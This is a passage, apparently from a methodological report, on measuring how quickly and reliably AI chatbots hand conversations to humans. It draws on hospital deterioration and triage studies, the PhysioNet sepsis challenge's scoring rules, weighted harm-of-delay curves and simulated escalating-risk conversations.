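Systems A and B each missed one of six needed handoffs, or 17 per cent, so both would fail the 5 per cent limit. Even a perfect score on six cases would not show that a system meets the limit. An evaluator must see 59 needed handoffs in a row without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate is below 5 per cent.

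Under-triage figures do not always distinguish late care from missing care. In the Swiss data behind *Inter-hospital transfer of polytrauma and severe traumatic brain injury patients*, 26 per cent of the patients at major trauma centres had first gone to a regional hospital and therefore reached the right place late. The data did not include patients who never left a regional hospital, so the true under-triage rate may be higher.

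### How fast harm grows

Delay does harm faster in cardiac arrest than in most emergencies, because the brain gets almost no oxygen while the heart is stopped. *Scoping review of the effectiveness of 10 high-impact initiatives* cites a Swedish study of witnessed cardiac arrests outside hospital, in which patients were less likely to survive for 30 days the longer the ambulance took to arrive. In a stroke or heart attack, a blocked artery usually starves part of the brain or heart of blood, and the damage builds up over minutes to hours.

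Sepsis usually develops over hours. *Delayed admission to the ICU is associated with increased in-hospital mortality* (Schnegelsberg, Mackenhauer and colleagues, 2014) studied patients with severe sepsis or septic shock at one Danish intensive care unit. Patients who went to a ward first were more likely to die in hospital than those who came directly from the emergency department. The unit had only 12 beds, so the study is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

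Researchers have far more data on long stays in emergency departments. The Office for National Statistics' *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025) covers 6.7 million people who visited a major emergency department in 2021 and 2022. It compares their odds of dying within 30 days of leaving, after adjusting for age, health, reason for attending and many other factors. The odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving.

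| Hours in the department | Odds of death, relative to two hours | Average growth in the odds per hour since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | |
| 3 | 1.1 | 10% |
| 6 | 1.6 | 13% |
| 9 | 1.9 | 6% |
| 12 | 2.1 | 3% |

The risk starts to rise at about two hours, climbs fastest between three and six, and then levels off. A score that penalised every hour of delay equally would not fit this curve. The curve excludes the 1.5 per cent of patients whom triage staff rated as needing immediate care, and everyone who died in the department. Including them would probably add a steep rise at the start.

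Relative risk alone can mislead an evaluator who wants to know where delay does the most harm. Among 20-year-olds, the odds of death were 4.6 times as high after 12 hours as after two, but the risk at two hours was only 0.02 per cent. The longer delay would therefore mean about seven more deaths per 10,000 patients, if it caused the whole difference. Among 80-year-olds, the risk at two hours was 0.8 per cent, so even a 50 per cent rise in the odds would mean about 40 more deaths per 10,000.

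In *Medical patient boarding in the emergency department as a source of crowding*, Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026) isolated the time patients spend only waiting for a bed. They studied 49,034 medical admissions through three English emergency departments between July 2023 and May 2025. Each extra four hours of this waiting was associated with 8.4 per cent higher odds of death within 30 days, or about 2 per cent per hour.

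Such results are easier to grasp as the number of delayed patients for each extra death. In an article for the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026) give a figure of one extra death for every 69 patients who wait more than four hours for a bed (1.4 per 100). *Scoping review of the effectiveness of 10 high-impact initiatives* cites an English figure of one for every 82 admitted patients whose transfer to a bed comes more than six to eight hours after arrival (1.2 per 100). Both figures hold only if the delay itself caused the extra deaths, which is hard to establish.

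### Deterioration on hospital wards

Patients on a ward are already in someone's care when they come to need more help, much as a chatbot's user is already in conversation. UK hospitals track this need with the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, which runs from 0 to 20 and rises as breathing, blood oxygen, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and consciousness move away from normal. Patients who score 5 or 6 should get an urgent assessment, and those who score 7 or more should get an emergency response from a team with critical care skills.

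Whebell, Prower and colleagues (2021), in *Increased time from physiological derangement to critical care admission associates with mortality*, used this score to set the moment when a transfer was due. They started the clock when a patient's score first reached 7, provided it didn't then drop below 5 before the patient entered critical care. They stopped it at the first heart rate recorded in the critical care unit. Earlier studies had mostly started the clock at arrival in the emergency department or at the decision to admit, which leaves out the time staff took to notice the problem.

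The researchers began with 6,549 unplanned admissions to critical care at two London hospitals. They excluded patients who came directly from the emergency department, those without a lasting high score and those with missing data, which left 632. The median delay was 6.3 hours, and 16.3 per cent of the patients died in critical care. After adjustment for age, severity of illness and other factors, each hour of delay multiplied the odds of death by 1.02 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.04). Among survivors, each hour was associated with a 1.2 per cent longer stay in critical care.

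An increase of two per cent per hour compounds. If the delay causes the difference, six more hours would raise a 16.3 per cent risk of death to about 18 per cent. The confidence interval runs from no increase to about 3.5 percentage points.

UK guidance recommends admission within four hours, but Whebell and colleagues found no jump in risk at that point. They think the risk more likely rises continuously. Under a strict four-hour target, a patient admitted after 3 hours 55 minutes would count as a success and one admitted ten minutes later as a failure, although their risks would hardly differ.

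The study includes only patients who eventually reached critical care. It excludes patients who died on the ward while waiting, because they have no admission time, just as C5 has no handoff time. It also excludes patients who recovered on the ward. The study can therefore estimate the harm from late admissions but not from missed ones.

### When staff do not call the team

Many hospitals have a rapid response team that ward staff should call when a patient's readings cross set limits. Researchers refer to noticing the problem and calling the team as the "afferent limb" of this system, and to the team's response as the "efferent limb". Afferent limb failure means that a patient met the documented criteria before a serious event, such as a cardiac arrest, but nobody called the team. It is a missed handoff in which a written rule defines when the handoff was due.

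*Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reviewed 31 studies of this process. In nine of them, calls were late or missing for 21.4 to 57 per cent of patients who had met the criteria, and the delays ranged from 15 minutes to 24 hours. Barwise and colleagues, who reported the 57 per cent figure, found that 15 per cent of patients with a delayed call died in hospital, compared with 8 per cent of those without a delay.

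Staff often knew the rule and chose not to follow it. In a study by Shearer and colleagues that Difonzo describes, 51.8 per cent of the missing calls were not made because staff believed the ward had the situation under control. Nurses in other studies said they would call the ward doctor first, or feared criticism for calling the team. An AI system's training may give it a similar preference for continuing by itself, although it does not fear criticism.

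The failure rate also depends on how consistently staff take readings. Wards with automated monitoring recorded breathing rates far more often than ordinary wards (75 against 17 per cent of the time), yet Tirkkonen and colleagues found more afferent limb failure among the monitored patients, at 81 against 53 per cent. Part of the reason may be that when nobody measures a patient's breathing, a breach of the limit goes unrecorded and cannot be counted as a failure. For the same reason, a chatbot's own risk score is a poor standard for judging when a handoff was due.

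*Quality Metrics for the Evaluation of Rapid Response Systems*, the proceedings of an international consensus conference, recommends several measures that suit handoffs well:

- **Predictable cardiac arrests.** These are arrests on a ward after a patient breached the calling criteria in the previous 24 hours. Breaches in the last 30 minutes don't count, because the team might not have had time to prevent the arrest.
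- **Timely review.** This is the share of patients with a breach whom critical care staff assessed within a time that the hospital had set beforehand.
- **Timely treatment.** This is the share of ward patients who received critical care within six hours of a breach.

The third measure counts treatment wherever it takes place, rather than transfer to an intensive care unit. Otherwise, a hospital could improve its figure by moving patients quickly without treating them any sooner. A chatbot operator could do much the same by transferring users promptly into a long queue. The 30-minute exclusion also helps by separating harm a human could have prevented from harm that came too quickly for anyone to help.

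A breach is still an imperfect sign that a patient needs help. *A retrospective records review comparing the care of patients* (Ede, Pickworth and colleagues, 2025) examined 340 ward patients who scored 7 or more but survived without intensive care. Staff followed the hospital's escalation policy in only 43.2 per cent of these cases. Yet 73.5 per cent of the patients avoided intensive care mainly because they responded to treatment on the ward, and 9.7 per cent still had a high score when they went home, often because of a long-term illness or Covid-19. An evaluator who assumed that every breach required a handoff would record many failures in which the patient came to no harm.

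### Why the measured cost of delay can be wrong

Ede and colleagues also reviewed 50 patients who went to intensive care and died. Staff had followed the escalation policy for 72 per cent of them, far more often than for the survivors, probably because they recognised who was sickest and acted faster for them. The difference doesn't show that escalation is dangerous, because the patients who died were older, had more illnesses and had higher warning scores, and the researchers had selected the survivors for avoiding intensive care and the others for entering it.

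Epidemiologists call this confounding by severity, and it would also affect a log of AI handoffs. Suppose each turn of delay adds 1 percentage point to a user's risk of harm. A service hands off high-risk users after one turn, which raises their risk from 20 to 21 per cent, and low-risk users after six turns, which raises theirs from 4 to 10 per cent. The users who waited longer come to harm about half as often, even though delay raised every user's risk.

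Adjusting for severity only accounts for what the records capture. In *Risk assessment in the first fifteen minutes*, patients with shorter stays in an emergency department were more likely to die, but the link disappeared after adjusting for their vital signs on arrival. A doctor also notices things that no score includes, such as how a patient looks.

Harris, Singer and colleagues (2018) tried to deal with these unrecorded differences in *Impact on mortality of prompt admission to critical care*. They followed 12,380 deteriorating ward patients in 48 British hospitals, of whom 2,411 entered critical care within four hours of an assessment. Of the promptly admitted patients, 36.7 per cent died within 90 days, compared with 28.6 per cent of the rest. Before adjustment for severity, their death rate at any given time was 1.42 times that of the rest, which made prompt admission seem harmful.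 After adjustment, the ratio was 0.98, so prompt admission seemed to make no difference.

The researchers then used the number of empty critical care beds as a natural experiment. Staff promptly admitted 21 per cent of patients when at least two beds were free, but only 9 per cent when none were. Patients were equally ill on average in both cases, so bed availability worked somewhat like random assignment. In an analysis using bed availability as an instrumental variable, prompt admission multiplied the odds of death by 0.68, though the confidence interval, from 0.42 to 1.10, includes 1, which would mean no effect. Among the 4,560 patients whom the assessors had recommended for critical care, the figure was 0.46, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.96.

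This is better evidence that delay causes deaths than a simple comparison would be, but it does not isolate the effect of delay. When the unit was full, patients were also less likely to receive critical care at all: 25 per cent received it within a week, compared with 38 per cent when at least two beds were free. The estimate therefore combines the harm from receiving critical care late with the harm from not receiving it.

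Harris and colleagues also explain why comparing prompt with late admissions is unfair. A doctor at the bedside chooses between admitting a patient now and watching for longer, and nobody knows until later which patients had a "delayed" admission. Of the 9,969 patients whom staff did not admit promptly, 1,990 entered critical care later. A study of late admissions would leave out the other 7,979, including everyone who recovered on the ward and everyone who died there. Nearly half of the patients who died in the first week never reached critical care.

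Confounding can also make delay look more harmful than it is. *Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients* reports that, among 6,170 patients, 30-day mortality was 44 per cent higher in those who waited more than four hours for a ward. But patients with poorer mental test scores and more illnesses were more likely to wait that long. The researchers adjusted for both, yet frail patients may differ in other ways that the records do not show. The Office for National Statistics found that, for people who came with eye complaints, spending 12 hours in an emergency department was associated with 7.9 times the odds of death. The wait itself is unlikely to have caused so large an increase. More plausibly, a few of these patients had a serious illness behind the symptom and stayed longer for tests.

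Even without confounding, the studies would give different answers, because they measure different intervals.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Office for National Statistics | arrival in the emergency department | departure from it |
| Howlett and colleagues | decision to admit | move to a ward bed |
| Harris and colleagues | assessment for critical care on the ward | admission to critical care |
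| Whebell and colleagues | first lasting high warning score | first heart rate in critical care |

The average patient in the study by Howlett and colleagues spent 3.5 hours in the emergency department before the decision to admit and 6.2 hours after it. The first clock in the table measures the full 9.7 hours, while the second measures only the time after the decision.

Measuring delay from a much earlier starting point can change what is being measured. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The association between hospital length of stay before rapid response system activation*, studied 11,612 patients in South Korea and measured time from hospital admission. Patients whose rapid response call came after five days or more had 1.6 times the odds of dying within 28 days, compared with those whose call came sooner. This is little evidence of the harm from a late call, because the "late" group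 would include a patient who deteriorated on day ten and got help within a minute.

### What carries over to AI handoffs

Emergency medicine's methods apply to AI handoffs better than its numbers do. An operator can sort cases by urgency, set a maximum wait for each category and reassess the user at every turn of the conversation. It can also set a stricter limit on missed handoffs than on unneeded ones. An evaluator can follow every case from the moment it met the criteria for a handoff, including cases that never reached a human.

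Operators could also use natural experiments. The length of the queue for human staff varies for reasons that have little to do with any one user, so an operator could compare similar users who arrived at quiet and busy times. This would measure the harm from waiting in the queue, but not the harm from an AI system detecting the problem late. In simulations, a tester can assign the delay at random, but can't learn from a simulated user how much the delay would harm a real one.

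The hospital data also suggest that unneeded handoffs can do harm beyond the staff time they use. Howlett and colleagues found that in a typical 25-bed department, every five additional patients waiting for a medical bed was associated with ambulance response times 7.9 minutes longer for the second most urgent category of calls and 51.9 minutes longer for the third. A chatbot that fills the queue for human help with unneeded handoffs will make the people who need that help wait longer.

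The hourly risks cannot be applied directly to AI handoffs. A 2 per cent rise in the odds of death per hour describes hospital patients with failing organs, and no formula converts it into turns of conversation. The rise also depends on what the specialists can do once they arrive. Difonzo notes that researchers still dispute how much rapid response systems improve outcomes, although recent meta-analyses found fewer cardiac arrests and deaths. If the human who takes over from an AI system can do little to help, a delay does little harm.

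Suicide risk is the hardest case, because nobody appears to have measured how the danger grows with each minute or turn of delay. Staff can check ward patients' vital signs every hour, and many outcomes follow within days. A suicidal crisis can pass, return or lead to an attempt weeks after the conversation, often without the operator finding out. Researchers also can't ethically run an experiment that randomly delays help to people in danger.

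The closest thing to a standard is category 2 of the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Australasian Triage Scale* (2024), which has a ten-minute limit and includes an "immediate threat to self or others" among its signs. An evaluator could adopt this limit, but should describe it as a clinical convention. It applies to people who are already in a hospital with staff nearby, so it may be too long for someone alone at home with a chatbot.

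Evaluators can compare some systems without a harm curve. In the five cases where a handoff was needed and both systems made one, System A acted five or six turns before System B. Both missed C5. As long as waiting longer never makes a user safer, System A's users are no worse off, however fast the harm grows. The only possible exception is C3, where System A handed off a turn too early. Evaluators need a harm curve when one system is faster in some cases and slower in others, or when they must weigh an hour's delay for one user against an unneeded handoff for another.

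## Building harm into the score

In a median delay, a turn of waiting in a refund dispute counts the same as one in a heart attack. To compare systems that are fast in different cases, an evaluator can assign a harm score to each turn of delay and each kind of error, then add up the scores.

### Adding up the cost of every case

Research on the early classification of time series deals with a similar trade-off. A program reads measurements one at a time and has to decide when it has seen enough to classify the case. In *Early Classification of Time Series*, Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024) give each decision a penalty for any error plus a penalty for delay, and recommend using the average over all cases for both training and testing. Their basic delay penalty depends only on the time since the first measurement, though they note that it can also depend on the true class. A score for handoffs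 needs this second kind of penalty, because delay harms nobody in a case that never needs a human.

Write *d*_i for the delay in case *i*, and *H*_i(*d*) for the harm that a delay of *d* does in that case. Then

total cost = sum of *H*_i(*d*_i) over late handoffs + sum of *e*_i over premature handoffs + *u* × number of unneeded handoffs + sum of *m*_i over missed handoffs.

Here *e*_i is the penalty for handing off too early, *u* the penalty for an unneeded handoff, and *m*_i the penalty for a missed one. A handoff exactly on time has no penalty.

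The penalty for a miss must be at least as high as the harm from a handoff at the last possible turn. Otherwise, a system could improve its score by not handing off a case when the handoff is already late.

Suppose that each turn of delay adds 10 units of harm in C6 and 1 unit in the other conversations. System B's late handoffs in C1 to C4 add 6, 7, 5 and 6 units, and its six-turn delay in C6 adds 60, for a total of 84. System A's late handoffs add only 2. System P is identical to System B except that it hands off C6 on time, so its five handoffs total 24 units. The median delay is six turns for both System B and System P, so the median does not reflect the most valuable improvement a developer could make to System B.

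### Four shapes of harm

The example assumes that each turn does the same harm as the one before. Other cases call for a different curve.

| Shape | Harm after a delay of *d* | Suitable cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | 0 up to *D*, then *K* | A customer must stop a payment before the bank sends it |
| Steady growth | *ad* | A user is locked out of an account and loses about the same amount of work each hour |
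| Accelerating growth | *a*(2^(*d*/*h*) − 1) | An agent writes faulty records that its later steps copy, or an intruder spreads through a network |
| Growth that levels off | *M*(1 − 2^(−*d*/*h*)) | Private data is leaking and most of it will be gone within minutes |

The harm added per turn doubles every *h* turns in the accelerating curve and halves every *h* turns in the levelling curve. *M* is the most harm that delay can do. The same formulas work with minutes instead of turns.

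The next table gives each curve the same harm, 60 units, after six turns. The deadline is three turns and *h* is two.

| Delay in turns | Fixed deadline | Steady | Accelerating | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 30 | 16 | 44 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 60 | 100 | 266 | 66 |

System B's delay in C6 causes 60 units of harm whichever curve applies, but the amount a shorter delay would prevent varies widely. Cutting the delay from six turns to three prevents all 60 units under the fixed deadline, 44 if harm accelerates and only 16 if it levels off.

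The shape of the harm curve also affects how a service should allocate its staff. If harm accelerates for two users, making both wait three turns causes 31 units of harm, while helping one immediately and the other after six turns causes 60. If harm levels off, making both wait equally causes 89 units, so it is better to help one of them immediately.

### The 2019 PhysioNet sepsis challenge

The fullest published precedent for such a score comes from a competition to predict sepsis in intensive care, which Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020) describe in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*. PhysioNet, a research resource for medical data, runs these competitions yearly with the Computing in Cardiology conference. The 2015 competition, on false heart alarms, used the score (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5FN), where TN counts the cases that correctly got no alarm. *Physics-Informed Deep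 Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (2026) still uses it. This score weighs a miss five times as much as a false alarm, but it has no time term, so Systems A and B would both score 0.57.

In 2019, the organisers released hourly records of 40,336 patients from two US hospital systems and kept back those of 24,819 patients from the same two systems and a third. For every hour, an algorithm had to either raise an alarm or not, using only the data available by then. Sepsis onset was the time when staff suspected an infection, as shown by orders for antibiotics or blood cultures, or when an organ failure score rose by two points, whichever came first. The rise had to come between 24 hours before the suspicion and 12 hours after it.

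Each hourly prediction earned or lost points. The values run in straight lines between the times in this table.

| Time | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12 hours before onset | −0.05 | 0 |
| 9 hours before | +0.5 | 0 |
| 6 hours before | +1 | 0 |
| At onset | +0.33 | −1.33 |
| 3 hours after | 0 | −2 |
| Any hour, patient never develops sepsis | −0.05 | 0 |

The best alarm comes six hours before onset because the aim is to treat patients before their organs fail. The organisers add up the points over all hours and patients, then normalise the total:

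normalised score = (total − total with no alarms) / (best possible total − total with no alarms).

A perfect algorithm therefore scores 1, and one that never raises an alarm scores 0. Several patterns of alarms for one septic patient show how the rule works.

| Alarms | Points | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour from 12 hours before onset to 3 hours after | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| Every hour from 6 hours before | 5.0 | 0.86 |
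| Every hour from onset | −2.7 | 0.42 |
| Once, 6 hours before | −9.0 | 0.06 |
| Never | −10.0 | 0.00 |

The 104 teams submitted 853 entries. In their 2019 manuscript, Reyna and colleagues report that the winning entry scored 0.360 on the full hidden data. It scored 0.43 at each of the two hospital systems that had supplied training data but −0.123 at the third. The other four leading teams also scored below zero there, so by this measure the third hospital system would have done better with no alarms than with any of the five leading entries.

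The area under the ROC curve, a conventional measure, did not reveal this failure. It measures how well an algorithm ranks septic patients above others, without fixing an alarm threshold. Algorithms that did well on it at one of the first two hospitals also tended to do well at the third, with rank correlations of about 0.94. For the new score, the correlations were close to zero, likely because thresholds suited to the first two hospitals produced too many or badly timed alarms at the third. An AI system's handoff threshold could fail in the same way when a company moves the system to a new group of users.

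### Criticisms of the sepsis score

The penalty for false alarms is very low. Catching one septic patient as early as the rule rewards scores 17.5 points more than missing that patient, enough to offset 350 hours of false alarms. *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* (2020), a later analysis of the challenge, describes false alarms as "lightly penalized".

Mohammad, Arunachalam and colleagues (2024), in *Early Prediction of Onset of Sepsis in Clinical Setting*, trained a model on records from a New York hospital and tried nine alarm thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The sepsis score was highest at a threshold of 0.1, at 0.641, but they chose 0.3 for live use, where the score was 0.494. Per 1,000 hospital stays, a threshold of 0.1 would flag about 112 patients, 52 of them correctly, while 0.3 would flag 62, 47 of them correctly. The lower threshold therefore finds five more septic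 patients and typically warns an hour sooner, but it also raises 45 more false alarms. By choosing 0.3, they in effect gave false alarms more weight than the challenge did.

Another problem is that the rule gives credit for every hour of alarm. A single alarm at the ideal time scores just 0.06, although it might bring a doctor to the bedside. *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (Handler, Feied and Gillam, 2021) objects to scores that give full credit to repeated alarms. The paper argues that the first correct alarm is useful, but later ones for the same event may only interrupt staff. It proposes scoring each prediction by its actual benefit or harm in the workflow.

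Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) prefer to score every hourly prediction because this resembles continuous monitoring. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, they tested one model on German intensive care records. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.67 with hourly scoring and 0.61 with a single prediction six hours before sepsis onset. They warn against using each patient's highest risk estimate, since a longer stay gives more chances of a high value.

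For handoffs, an evaluator can satisfy both sides by letting the system decide at every turn whether to hand off, but scoring only the first handoff. The reward should peak when the handoff is due, not six hours earlier, unless the goal is to predict that a human will be needed.

### Where the weights come from

Reyna and colleagues chose their values to reflect "broad clinical realities" and note that a hospital can substitute its own. They did not derive these values from measured deaths, even though the official challenge page, PhysioNet's *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (2019), cites a rise in mortality of roughly 4 to 8 per cent for each hour treatment is delayed.

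Where measured outcomes exist, they are the best basis for weights, but even the hospital estimates are uncertain, and nobody has comparable data for most chatbot cases.

Experts can set the cost of delay, as in *When to Classify Events in Open Times Series?* (2022), a paper on predicting machine failures that lets this cost take any form. For handoffs, an evaluator could ask staff how many unneeded handoffs they would accept to save a user like the one in C6 one turn of waiting. If they answer two, and that turn costs 10 units, an unneeded handoff costs 5. The evaluator could then ask the same question about a routine case, where a turn costs 1 unit. The answer should be a fifth of an unneeded handoff, so if staff also answer two, their judgements are inconsistent.

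A third way to set the weights is to use service targets. If reaching the maximum wait is equally bad in every triage category, each minute of waiting should count six times as much in a category with a 10-minute limit as in one with a 60-minute limit. This assumption probably understates the weight of urgent cases, because a patient who reaches the 10-minute limit may be in danger of dying.

The right weights also depend on how people use the system. Handler and colleagues compare two uses of a program that predicts which patients will deteriorate. In one, the program assigns patients to intensive care or an ordinary ward, so a miss can put a patient in the wrong unit. In the other, a doctor decides first and the program only suggests a change, so a miss loses a possible benefit but adds no new danger. Likewise, a missed handoff does more harm if a chatbot is the user's only contact than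 if a nurse is reading the same conversation.

Weights can become outdated too. Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues (2026), in *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes*, point out that the balance between errors and delay shifts as treatments, clinical rules and hospital workload change. They keep the classifier fixed and update the part that decides when to act, using the penalties for errors and delay observed in use. Their experiments, on synthetic data, suggest this helps. An evaluator comparing two versions of a system should still score both with the same weights, because otherwise a change in the weights could look like a change in the system.

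A developer should not set the weights alone, because it pays for the human staff and benefits when delay carries little weight. Users who wait and frontline staff who take the cases know things the developer doesn't. A reasonable arrangement is for specialists to propose the weights, users and frontline staff to review them, and the evaluator to publish them before the test.

### The burden on staff

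Unneeded handoffs take up staff time and can also make staff slower to respond to real cases. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* (Gupta, Chauhan and colleagues, 2024) describes how frequent false alarms lead to "alarm fatigue", in which clinicians respond less and treatment comes later. A fixed penalty per unneeded handoff doesn't capture this effect, since the tenth in an hour probably does more harm than the first.

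One reply is that software can reduce the burden without raising the threshold for a first alarm. Handler and colleagues suggest "snoozing", which suppresses further alarms for a set time after the first. They report that it can often make alarms considerably more precise without missing more events. Snoozing helps when a monitor keeps flagging the same conversation, but not when many different users each trigger one unneeded handoff. Requiring two warning signs before a handoff would reduce those unneeded handoffs, but in C6 it could add a penalty of 10 units for each extra turn.

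When staff are limited, the harm from an unneeded handoff depends on who is waiting. Suppose one person handles cases in order of arrival, an unneeded handoff takes six minutes, and a turn lasts two minutes. Everyone behind that handoff then waits three more turns. If one user like the one in C6 and four routine users are waiting, the handoff adds 30 + 12 = 42 units of harm. If nobody is waiting, it only takes up the staff member's time.

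Sorting the queue by urgency would put the urgent user first and reduce the added harm to 12 units, but only if the system passes on a reliable urgency rating with the case. An evaluator who cannot model the queue can instead set a daily limit on the handoffs staff can take and compare the harm from delay and missed cases at that limit.

### Harm from abrupt referral

A handoff or referral can also hurt the user, especially when a chatbot that has seemed supportive suddenly refuses to continue. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Some users described shame, anger or a sense of losing a friend. Others could not use the help they were offered, and one avoided the US crisis line 988 because she feared it would trace her location or lead to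 a police visit.

The survey participants rated the effect of refusals as close to neutral, at 3.49 in the short term and 4.07 in the long term on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The survey is weak evidence of how often refusals do harm, because only 13 of the users had experienced one themselves and the scenarios came mostly from online complaints.

The professionals interviewed still generally favoured referral. They accepted that it could feel like abandonment, but thought it riskier to let a chatbot handle a crisis. One user who was angry at the time later agreed that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. The penalty for an abrupt referral should therefore be well below the penalty for a missed handoff in a crisis, but above zero.

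Much of this harm comes from the chatbot's withdrawal from the conversation, which is separate from the decision to involve a human. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, had 43 therapists and trainees play clients who disclosed one risk factor after another to OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. As the risk factors added up, the model became less likely to invite further conversation, contrary to clinical guidance. The study covered one model and did not measure the effect on real users, but an evaluator can score the fault it identified by adding a separate penalty for each turn in which the system has stopped engaging and no human has taken over.

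Participants in Tang and colleagues' study also suggested remedies, including asking clarifying questions before refusing, offering a choice of services and checking later whether the user got help. A clarifying question adds a turn. In a routine case, the example's weights count that turn as 1 unit, which is worthwhile if the question often prevents an unneeded handoff. In C6 the turn counts as 10 units, so the system should start the transfer first and ask while the user waits.

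### Testing whether the weights decide the ranking

Since every weight is uncertain, the evaluator should vary each one and report where the ranking changes. *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification* (2021) compares its methods at delay penalties from 0.0001 to 1.

The first weight to consider is that of C6. System P hands off C6 on time and C1 to C4 late. A hypothetical System Q hands off C1 to C4 on time and C6 six turns late. Both miss C5 and hand off C7 unnecessarily.

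| | Median delay | Delay cost if C6 weighs 10 | Delay cost if C6 weighs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| System Q | 0 | 60 | 18 |

The ranking flips when a turn in C6 is weighted four times as heavily as a turn elsewhere. People could reasonably choose a weight on either side of this threshold. Suppose C6 belongs in triage category 2, with a ten-minute limit, and the other cases in category 3. The Australasian limit for category 3 is 30 minutes, which gives C6 a weight of 3 and puts System Q ahead. The Manchester limit is 60 minutes, which gives a weight of 6 and puts System P ahead.

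The penalty for an unneeded handoff, *u*, stays at 10, the weight used in C6. A premature handoff gets half that penalty, since the human at least receives a case that needs them, and a missed handoff gets the same penalty as 20 turns of delay. Renault and colleagues recommend including naive baselines, so the table adds a system that hands off everyone at turn 1.

| System | Total cost | *u* = 2 | *u* = 5 | *u* = 10 | *u* = 20 |
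|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 22 + 1.5*u* | 25 | 29.5 | 37 | 52 |
| System P | 44 + *u* | 46 | 49 | 54 | 64 |
| System B | 104 + *u* | 106 | 109 | 114 | 124 |
| Everyone at turn 1 | 7*u* | 14 | 35 | 70 | 140 |

Handing off everyone at once scores best when *u*, the penalty for an unneeded handoff, is below 4. It falls behind System P when *u* passes 7.3 and behind System B when *u* passes 17.3. System A stays ahead of System B until *u* reaches 164, which is more than the penalty for 16 turns of delay in the most urgent case. An evaluator can therefore rank System A above System B with confidence, but must know what staff time is worth before rejecting handing off everyone.

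The assumption about how harm depends on delay needs the same test. If the routine cases had a fixed deadline of seven turns instead of steadily growing harm, System P's late handoffs would add no harm, and it would beat System Q at any positive weight for C6.

### When to report urgency levels separately

If the plausible weights fall on both sides of a flip point, as they do for Systems P and Q, a single total mostly reflects the evaluator's choice of weights. In that case, it is better to publish the missed handoffs and delays for each level of urgency so that readers can apply their own weights.

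Separate results are also necessary when urgent cases are rare. Suppose 1,000 conversations need a handoff and only five are as urgent as C6. An update makes the 995 routine handoffs one turn faster and the five urgent ones 15 turns slower. The routine cases save 995 units and the urgent ones add 750, so the total improves although the people in most danger wait much longer. Raising the weight to 20 would reverse this result, but a larger number of routine cases could still outweigh the urgent ones. The evaluator should add extra urgent cases to the test, because five are too few to estimate a typical delay or a miss rate.

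Some harms have no agreed common unit. A bank's chatbot might handle both disputed charges and customers who mention suicide, and any weighting of one against the other would be hard to defend. The bank can set a maximum miss rate and a maximum delay for the crisis cases, reject any system that exceeds either, and use the weighted total to choose among the rest. A single total is enough when the cases are similar and the people affected accept the weights, or when a developer needs one number to train a system. Even then, the developer should check performance at each urgency level before release.

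## Testing chatbots with conversations that grow more dangerous

To measure delay, testers need conversations in which a handoff becomes necessary partway through and the danger keeps growing afterwards. They simulate the user for ethical reasons. Most of the chatbots in the studies below have no human staff to hand off to, so the studies measure how long the chatbot takes to make a referral instead.

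### Scripted and adaptive users

In a fixed script, the user's messages stay the same whatever the chatbot replies. Every chatbot should therefore hand off to a human at the same point, so the tester can compare their delays directly. But a chatbot gains nothing by asking a good question, because the question doesn't change the next message.

When a second language model plays the user and adapts to the chatbot's replies, a good question can lead the user to disclose the danger, so the moment of disclosure varies between conversations. A tester can control this with a disclosure rule. For example, the simulated user might reveal a suicide plan as soon as the chatbot asks about suicide, or at turn 10 if it hasn't asked by then. Suppose one chatbot asks at turn 3, learns of the plan at turn 4 and refers the user at turn 5. A second chatbot never asks, and refers the user at turn 10, as soon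 as the plan is revealed. Measured from the disclosure, the second chatbot is one turn faster, even though it made the referral five turns later in the conversation. The tester should therefore also report the time from the first message to the referral.

A branching script is a compromise in which the wording of every line is fixed, but the chatbot's reply determines which line comes next. In the script Nepal and colleagues used to study refusals, the user refuses again only if the chatbot has repeated its referral.

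### How fast the danger grows

Most chatbots refer users to a human immediately after an explicit disclosure of risk, so testers can rank them by speed only if the script reveals the danger more gradually. But experts are then more likely to disagree about when the chatbot should have referred the user.

Chatbots also seem to handle the early stages worse than later ones. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) scripted 2,160 scenarios involving suicide, psychosis and four other problems. The user in each scenario moved through three to five clinical stages, with three to five messages in each. A language model judged whether each reply improved the situation, worsened it or made no difference. GPT-5's replies improved it 76.4 per cent of the time at the first stage and 93.0 per cent at the fourth.

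Hindsight may explain part of this difference. The judge received a description of each scenario that included its expected harmful outcome, but not the earlier conversation.

A tester can separate the effect of severity from that of length by running the same story at several speeds, such as over 5, 10 and 30 messages. A chatbot that responds to the content will refer the user to a human at about the same point in the story each time. One that loses track in long conversations will make the referral later in the slow version, or not at all.

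### Repeated runs and a judge that can tell the time

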